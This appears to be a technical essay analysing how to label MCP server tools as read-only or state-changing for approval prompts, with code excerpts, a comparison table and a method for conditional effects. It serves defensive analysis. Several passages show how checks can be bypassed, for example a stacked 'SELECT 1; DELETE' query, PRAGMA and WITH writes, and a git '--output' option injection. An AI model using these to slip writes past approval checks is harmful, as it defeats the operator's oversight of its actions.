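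*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) applies the same approach to the analyser's own rules, which a language model proposes and a solver verifies as sound. For side effects, a model could propose that a library function writes no files, and a checker could search the library's code for any path to a known write. The model could then safely mark library calls as harmless, at least when the checker can follow the library's code. This wouldn't work for a remote payment service, because the checker can't read its code.

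Mitchell and Wang propose a method called agentic interpretation for questions that no checker can settle. It breaks a question into small claims, such as "`history.put` changes nothing outside the process", and has an agent look for evidence in code, documentation and security notices. Each claim gets one grade for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against, each "none", "weak" or "strong". When a claim's grade rises, the method rechecks any claims that depend on that claim. Grades never fall in the basic version, so each claim can change at most four times, and the process must end if the number of claims is limited.

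Mitchell and Wang prove only that the process ends. They acknowledge that it can't make the model's conclusions sound, and that the order in which it examines claims may affect the answer. The paper is a proposal, with a worked example about invented libraries but no implementation or experiments. One refinement would still be useful for reviewing tools, because it records what each piece of evidence rests on, from a model's unsupported opinion up to an inspection of the source code. An operator could then accept "read-only" only when strong evidence from source code inspection supports it, and have a person review the other tools.

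## Labelling the tools of real MCP servers by hand

The Model Context Protocol project publishes reference servers that are small enough for one person to label. It maintains servers for files, Git and web pages, among others, and has archived one for SQLite. The project describes them as teaching material, not production software, so they are probably easier to analyse than most deployed servers. Five of the six tools below come from these four servers, and the sixth is a community tool that sends web requests. The code samples are short equivalents of the real code, and those for editing files and running SQL follow community versions of the same tools.

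Each tool gets two predicted labels to compare with its true label. One comes from a heap purity analysis that uses Sălcianu and Rinard's 2005 definition, so it counts only memory effects. The analysis labels pure tools read-only and all others state-changing.

The other answer comes from checking which library calls the tool can reach in a call graph, using models of the library functions. The answer is "state-changing" if the tool can reach a call that always writes. It is "unknown" if the tool can reach no such call but can reach one that may write, depending on a value. Otherwise it is "read-only". A model may use a constant in the call, such as a file mode, to determine whether the call writes. We assume that both analyses can handle asynchronous code and have a correct model of every library function.

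In the true labels, a tool still counts as read-only if its effects are limited to log lines, the access time that an operating system may record when a program reads a file, and the file timestamps that Git caches for its own use. Anything a remote service does in response to a `GET` request is also exempt, because HTTP reserves `GET` for retrieving data.

### Reading and editing files

`read_text_file` returns the text of a file, or only its first or last lines. Glama's *Read Text File*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, shows the code. The handler checks the path and then takes one of these routes (a third, for the first lines, is similar):

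- `readTextFileHandler` → `readFileContent` → `fs.readFile`
- `readTextFileHandler` → `tailFile` → `fs.stat`, `fs.open`

`tailFile` finds the last lines by repeatedly filling a small buffer from the end of the file and adding lines to an array. It creates the buffer and the array itself, so the tool is pure. It also opens the file with the constant mode `'r'`, which permits only reading, so reachability gives "read-only" too. Both answers are correct. A model of `fs.open` that ignored the mode would have to return "unknown".

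`edit_file` replaces passages in a file and returns a diff, which lists the changed lines. If the argument `dryRun` is true, it returns the diff without saving anything:

```ts
async function editFile(args) {
  const path = await validatePath(args.path);
  return applyEdits(path, args.edits, args.dryRun);
}

async function applyEdits(path, edits, dryRun) {
  const before = await fs.readFile(path, "utf-8");
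  const after = replaceText(before, edits);
  if (!dryRun) await fs.writeFile(path, after, "utf-8");
  return makeDiff(before, after);
}
```

The `if` around the write is modelled on a community server listed by Glama. `editFile` calls `applyEdits`, which calls `fs.writeFile`. No object in the program changes, so the heap analysis wrongly labels the tool read-only. The reachability analysis correctly labels it state-changing.

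But that label also covers dry runs. The server's documentation, Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, advises users to preview every edit with `dryRun` before applying it. If an agent follows this advice, its user has to approve two calls for each edit, although the first changes nothing.

### SQL strings

The archived SQLite server has one tool for reading and another for writing, according to Glama's *SQLite MCP Server*. Each takes a string of SQL. The version in Glama's *MCP SQLite Server* works roughly like this:

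```ts
function readQuery(sql) {
  if (!/^\s*select/i.test(sql)) throw new Error("SELECT only");
  return run(sql);
}

function writeQuery(sql) {
  if (/^\s*select/i.test(sql)) throw new Error("no SELECT");
  return run(sql);
}

function run(sql) { return db.all(sql); }
```

The call chain for `read_query` is `readQuery` → `run` → `db.all`. The heap analysis labels the tool read-only because the query returns new objects and changes no existing ones. This label is correct, but `write_query` gets the same one even though it can empty a table. The reachability analysis returns "unknown" for both tools because both pass `db.all` a string supplied in the call, and the analysis ignores the checks on that string's first word.

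`read_query` is read-only if the database driver runs one statement per call, as Python's `execute` does for SQLite. Otherwise, the string `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM notes` would pass the `SELECT` check and delete the notes. A single `SELECT` can't change a SQLite database unless the application has added a function that does so. In PostgreSQL, a `SELECT` can call a stored function that writes, so the same check wouldn't rule out changes even from a single statement.

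How much the local code shows about whether a call only reads depends on where the SQL comes from. The server's `list_tables` tool takes no input, so its query can be a constant `SELECT`, which a model can classify as a read. `describe_table` in the community version inserts a table name into an otherwise fixed string, and the fixed beginning is enough to classify the call if the driver accepts only one statement. When the agent supplies the whole string, the code shows only the limits that its own checks enforce.

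Checking the first word of a SQL statement works only if the list of permitted words is narrow. A SQLite server by Shapira (2026) accepts `SELECT`, `PRAGMA`, `EXPLAIN` and `WITH` in its read-only mode. In SQLite, a statement that starts with `WITH` can end in a `DELETE`, and `PRAGMA user_version = 5` writes a number into the database file. A list this broad needs a second safeguard, such as a read-only connection.

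It is also safer for the library model to mark `execute` as the write than `commit`. According to Python's documentation, an `INSERT` opens a transaction that the program has to commit before the database saves the change. But some programs use a mode in which each statement takes effect immediately, and a model that marked only `commit` would miss those writes.

### HTTP methods

Glama's *fetch-url* describes a community tool that takes a web address and an HTTP method. The method defaults to `GET`, but the agent can also choose `POST`, `PUT` or `DELETE`. The handler passes both arguments directly to `fetch` in undici, an HTTP library for Node.js.

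The heap analysis labels the tool read-only because the response is a new object. The true label is state-changing, since a `DELETE` request can remove a record, and the heap analysis misses this effect. The reachability analysis returns "unknown" because the HTTP method is an argument.

If a tool's request method is always `GET`, reachability analysis would label it "read-only". The reference tool `fetch`, described in Glama's *Fetch MCP Server*, only retrieves pages, and a copy of its code listed by Glama uses a fixed `get` call to check whether a site permits automated access. But the local code doesn't show what the remote service does with the request. Some newsletter unsubscribe links, for example, take effect as soon as a program requests them.

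The exemption for `GET` hides such cases. They matter more for a tool like `fetch`, where the agent picks the address, than for a weather lookup, where the address is fixed. An operator can reduce the risk by starting the server with a list of permitted hosts.

### A fetch that installs software

`fetch` has another effect, which occurs when it converts a page from HTML to markdown. Its chain has three parts:

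- `fetch` → check of the site's rules → HTTP `GET`
- `fetch` → request for the page → HTTP `GET`
- `fetch` → conversion to markdown → `npm install`, then `node`

The conversion works best with some JavaScript packages. If Node.js is present and these packages are missing, the server runs `npm install` during the tool call, which downloads the packages to disk. The server then runs their code. According to Glama, pinning the server's version doesn't pin the versions of these packages.

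`fetch` is state-changing by the definition used here. Unlike a saved web page, the packages contain new code that the server will run, so an operator would be unwise to exempt them along with other caches.

Reachability analysis correctly labels the tool "state-changing" because the tool can reach `npm install`. The heap analysis gives the same label, but only because the server records the installation attempt in memory, which changes existing state. The server needs this record to avoid trying the installation more than once per process. A tool that only counted its own calls would get the same label from the heap analysis.

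A poor library model could easily hide this effect. The conversion uses the Python library readabilipy, which someone could reasonably model as turning HTML into text with no effects. The library's page, *readabilipy 0.3.0*, advises users to install Node.js before the library so that the JavaScript part is installed too. Someone who wrote a model from that page would not expect an installation in the middle of a tool call. Testing could also miss the installation, because the packages are already there after the first successful run.

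### Git commands behind a dispatcher

`git_diff_unstaged` shows changes that the user hasn't yet staged for a commit. In the version shown in Glama's *git_diff_unstaged*, one handler receives every tool call and chooses a function by the tool's name:

```python
async def call_tool(name, arguments):
    repo = git.Repo(arguments["repo_path"])
    match name:
        case "git_diff_unstaged":
            return git_diff_unstaged(repo)
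        case "git_commit":
            return git_commit(repo, arguments["message"])

def git_diff_unstaged(repo):
    return repo.git.diff("--unified=3")
```

The call chain is `call_tool` → `git_diff_unstaged` → `repo.git.diff` → a new process that runs `git diff`. The `repo` object is new, so the heap analysis labels the tool read-only. Reachability analysis from `call_tool` also finds `git_commit`, so it wrongly labels the tool state-changing. *Git*, the documentation of the current version, lists twelve tools, five of which change the repository. An analysis that started at a shared handler would raise false alarms for the other seven.

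Starting at the right branch removes this false alarm, and in the current version each tool is a separate function. But a second dispatcher remains inside GitPython, the library behind `repo.git`. The `repo.git` object has no ordinary `diff` method, so when the program calls `repo.git.diff`, the library uses the name as a Git command and starts Git through a routine that all such commands share. An analysis that follows the call into this routine finds a new process with a computed command, so it returns "unknown". To get "read-only", someone has to write a model for each Git command.

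`git_diff` needs more care than `git_diff_unstaged` because it takes the name of a branch or commit from the agent. If an agent passed `--output=notes.txt` instead and the server forwarded it unchecked, Git would write the diff to that file. The current server guards against inserted options. `git_diff_unstaged` avoids the problem because its only variable option is a number of context lines, which always follows `--unified=`.

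A repository's own configuration can also name an external program for `git diff` to run, so the true label of read-only assumes that the operator trusts the repositories the server can reach. Without the server's `--repository` option, these are all the repositories its process can access.

### The labels compared

The last column shows when an individual call is read-only, under the same exemptions and assumptions.

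| Tool | Heap purity | Reachability | True label | A call is read-only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_text_file` | read-only | read-only | read-only | always |
| `edit_file` | read-only (missed effect) | state-changing | state-changing | `dryRun` is true |
| `read_query` | read-only | unknown | read-only | always |
| `fetch-url` | read-only (missed effect) | unknown | state-changing | `method` is `GET` |
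| `fetch` | state-changing | state-changing | state-changing | `raw` is true |
| `git_diff_unstaged` | read-only | state-changing (false alarm) | read-only | always |

The heap analysis has two missed effects, no false alarms and no unknowns. Reachability has one false alarm, two unknowns and no missed effects, though that last result follows from the assumption that every library model is correct. An operator who used reachability and treated "unknown" as "state-changing" would recognise only one of the three read-only tools. These counts don't estimate error rates, because the six tools were chosen to cover different difficulties.

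The heap analysis doesn't separate read-only tools from state-changing ones, even though it gives four correct labels in the table. Three of these are for tools that happen to be read-only, and the fourth is the accident with `fetch`. If the analysis instead treated every library call as impure, as some of the stricter Java analyses do with code they can't inspect, it still wouldn't separate the tools, because it would label all six state-changing.

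The declared annotations match the true labels for `read_text_file`, `edit_file` and `git_diff_unstaged`, but `fetch` declares `readOnlyHint: true` even though it may trigger an installation. iqdoctor and Valeriy_Pavlovich explain in *feat(filesystem): add ToolAnnotations hints to filesystem tools* that the file server got its annotations because clients such as ChatGPT Apps were asking users to confirm plain reads.

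### Conditions instead of labels

For half of these tools, a single label hides a difference between calls. An analysis can keep the difference by storing each effect with the condition under which it may happen. Let E(f) be a set of pairs (e, c), where e is an effect and c is a condition on the parameters of f. Suppose f calls g, and the program reaches that call only if condition d holds. Then for every pair (e, c) in E(g), the analysis adds

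(e, d ∧ c[parameters := arguments])

to E(f). The brackets mean that the analysis replaces g's parameters with the arguments that f passes. It drops the pair if the resulting condition can never be true.

For the edit tool, E(`applyEdits`) contains the pair (file write, not `dryRun`). `editFile` passes `args.dryRun`, so its pair is (file write, not `args.dryRun`). The method also removes the earlier false alarm for `get_settings`. The deletion requires `reset` to be true, but `get_settings` always passes `False`, so the analysis drops the pair.

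Some conditions depend on things that nobody can check before the call. For example, `fetch` installs packages if `raw` is false, the page is HTML, Node.js is present and the packages are missing. The analysis can drop the last three requirements and keep "`raw` is false". This is sound because dropping a requirement can only make the analysis predict the effect more often.

The application that asks for approval then has to evaluate the condition with the same values the tool will receive. In `edit_file`, `dryRun` defaults to false, so a call that omits it writes to the file. The application should skip the prompt only if the call explicitly sets `dryRun` to the Boolean `true`. JavaScript treats any non-empty string as true, so if a server failed to check argument types, the string `"false"` would cause a dry run. The stricter rule at worst causes an unnecessary prompt.

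To tell whether a SQL query is read-only, the application would have to parse it and know which functions the database has, whereas for `fetch-url` it only needs to check whether the method is `GET`.

A label may also be conditional on how the operator starts the server. With the option `--no-readability-js`, the `fetch` server never starts Node.js or npm, so the tool is read-only under the exemption for `GET` requests. A plain reachability analysis would still wrongly flag the tool as state-changing, because the installation code remains in the program. An analysis that received the startup options as constants could rule that code out, but the resulting label would apply only to servers started with `--no-readability-js`.

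### Splitting a tool

MCP's annotations describe a whole tool, so a client that relies on them can't use a condition on an argument. The server's developer can solve this by offering two tools:

```ts
async function previewEdit(args) {
  const edit = await computeEdit(args.path, args.edits);
  return edit.diff;
}

async function saveEdit(args) {
  const edit = await computeEdit(args.path, args.edits);
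  await fs.writeFile(edit.path, edit.text, "utf-8");
  return edit.diff;
}
```

`computeEdit` reads the file and computes the new text but writes nothing. Reachability analysis now labels `previewEdit` "read-only" and `saveEdit` "state-changing" without tracking any conditions. If both tools called the old `applyEdits` with a constant `dryRun`, an analysis with one summary per function would label both "state-changing". Developers should therefore move the write out of the shared helper when they split a tool. The main disadvantage is that the agent's model has one more tool description to process.

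The SQLite server offers separate tools for reading and writing, but both use the same helper and the same database connection, so reachability can't distinguish them. In the forum thread *Allow only SELECT statements in a read-write database* (2020), Simon Slavin suggests opening a second, read-only connection for code that should not write. A Python server listed by Glama opens its database with the constant setting `mode=ro`. A library model can use that constant to show that no query on the connection changes the database file, whatever string the agent sends.

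That setting protects only the one file. SQLite's `VACUUM INTO` command copies a database into a new file, and it works over a read-only connection. `read_query` would therefore still need its check for `SELECT`, and an "unknown" would remain unless the analysis accounted for that check.

Some servers offer a tool that changes data only if the operator enables it. The Go server described in pkg.go.dev's *sqlite mcp* has an `execute_query` tool for `SELECT` statements and adds `execute_statement` only in read-write mode. An operator who needs only lookups can leave that mode off, so that the agent has no data-changing tool that would need approval.
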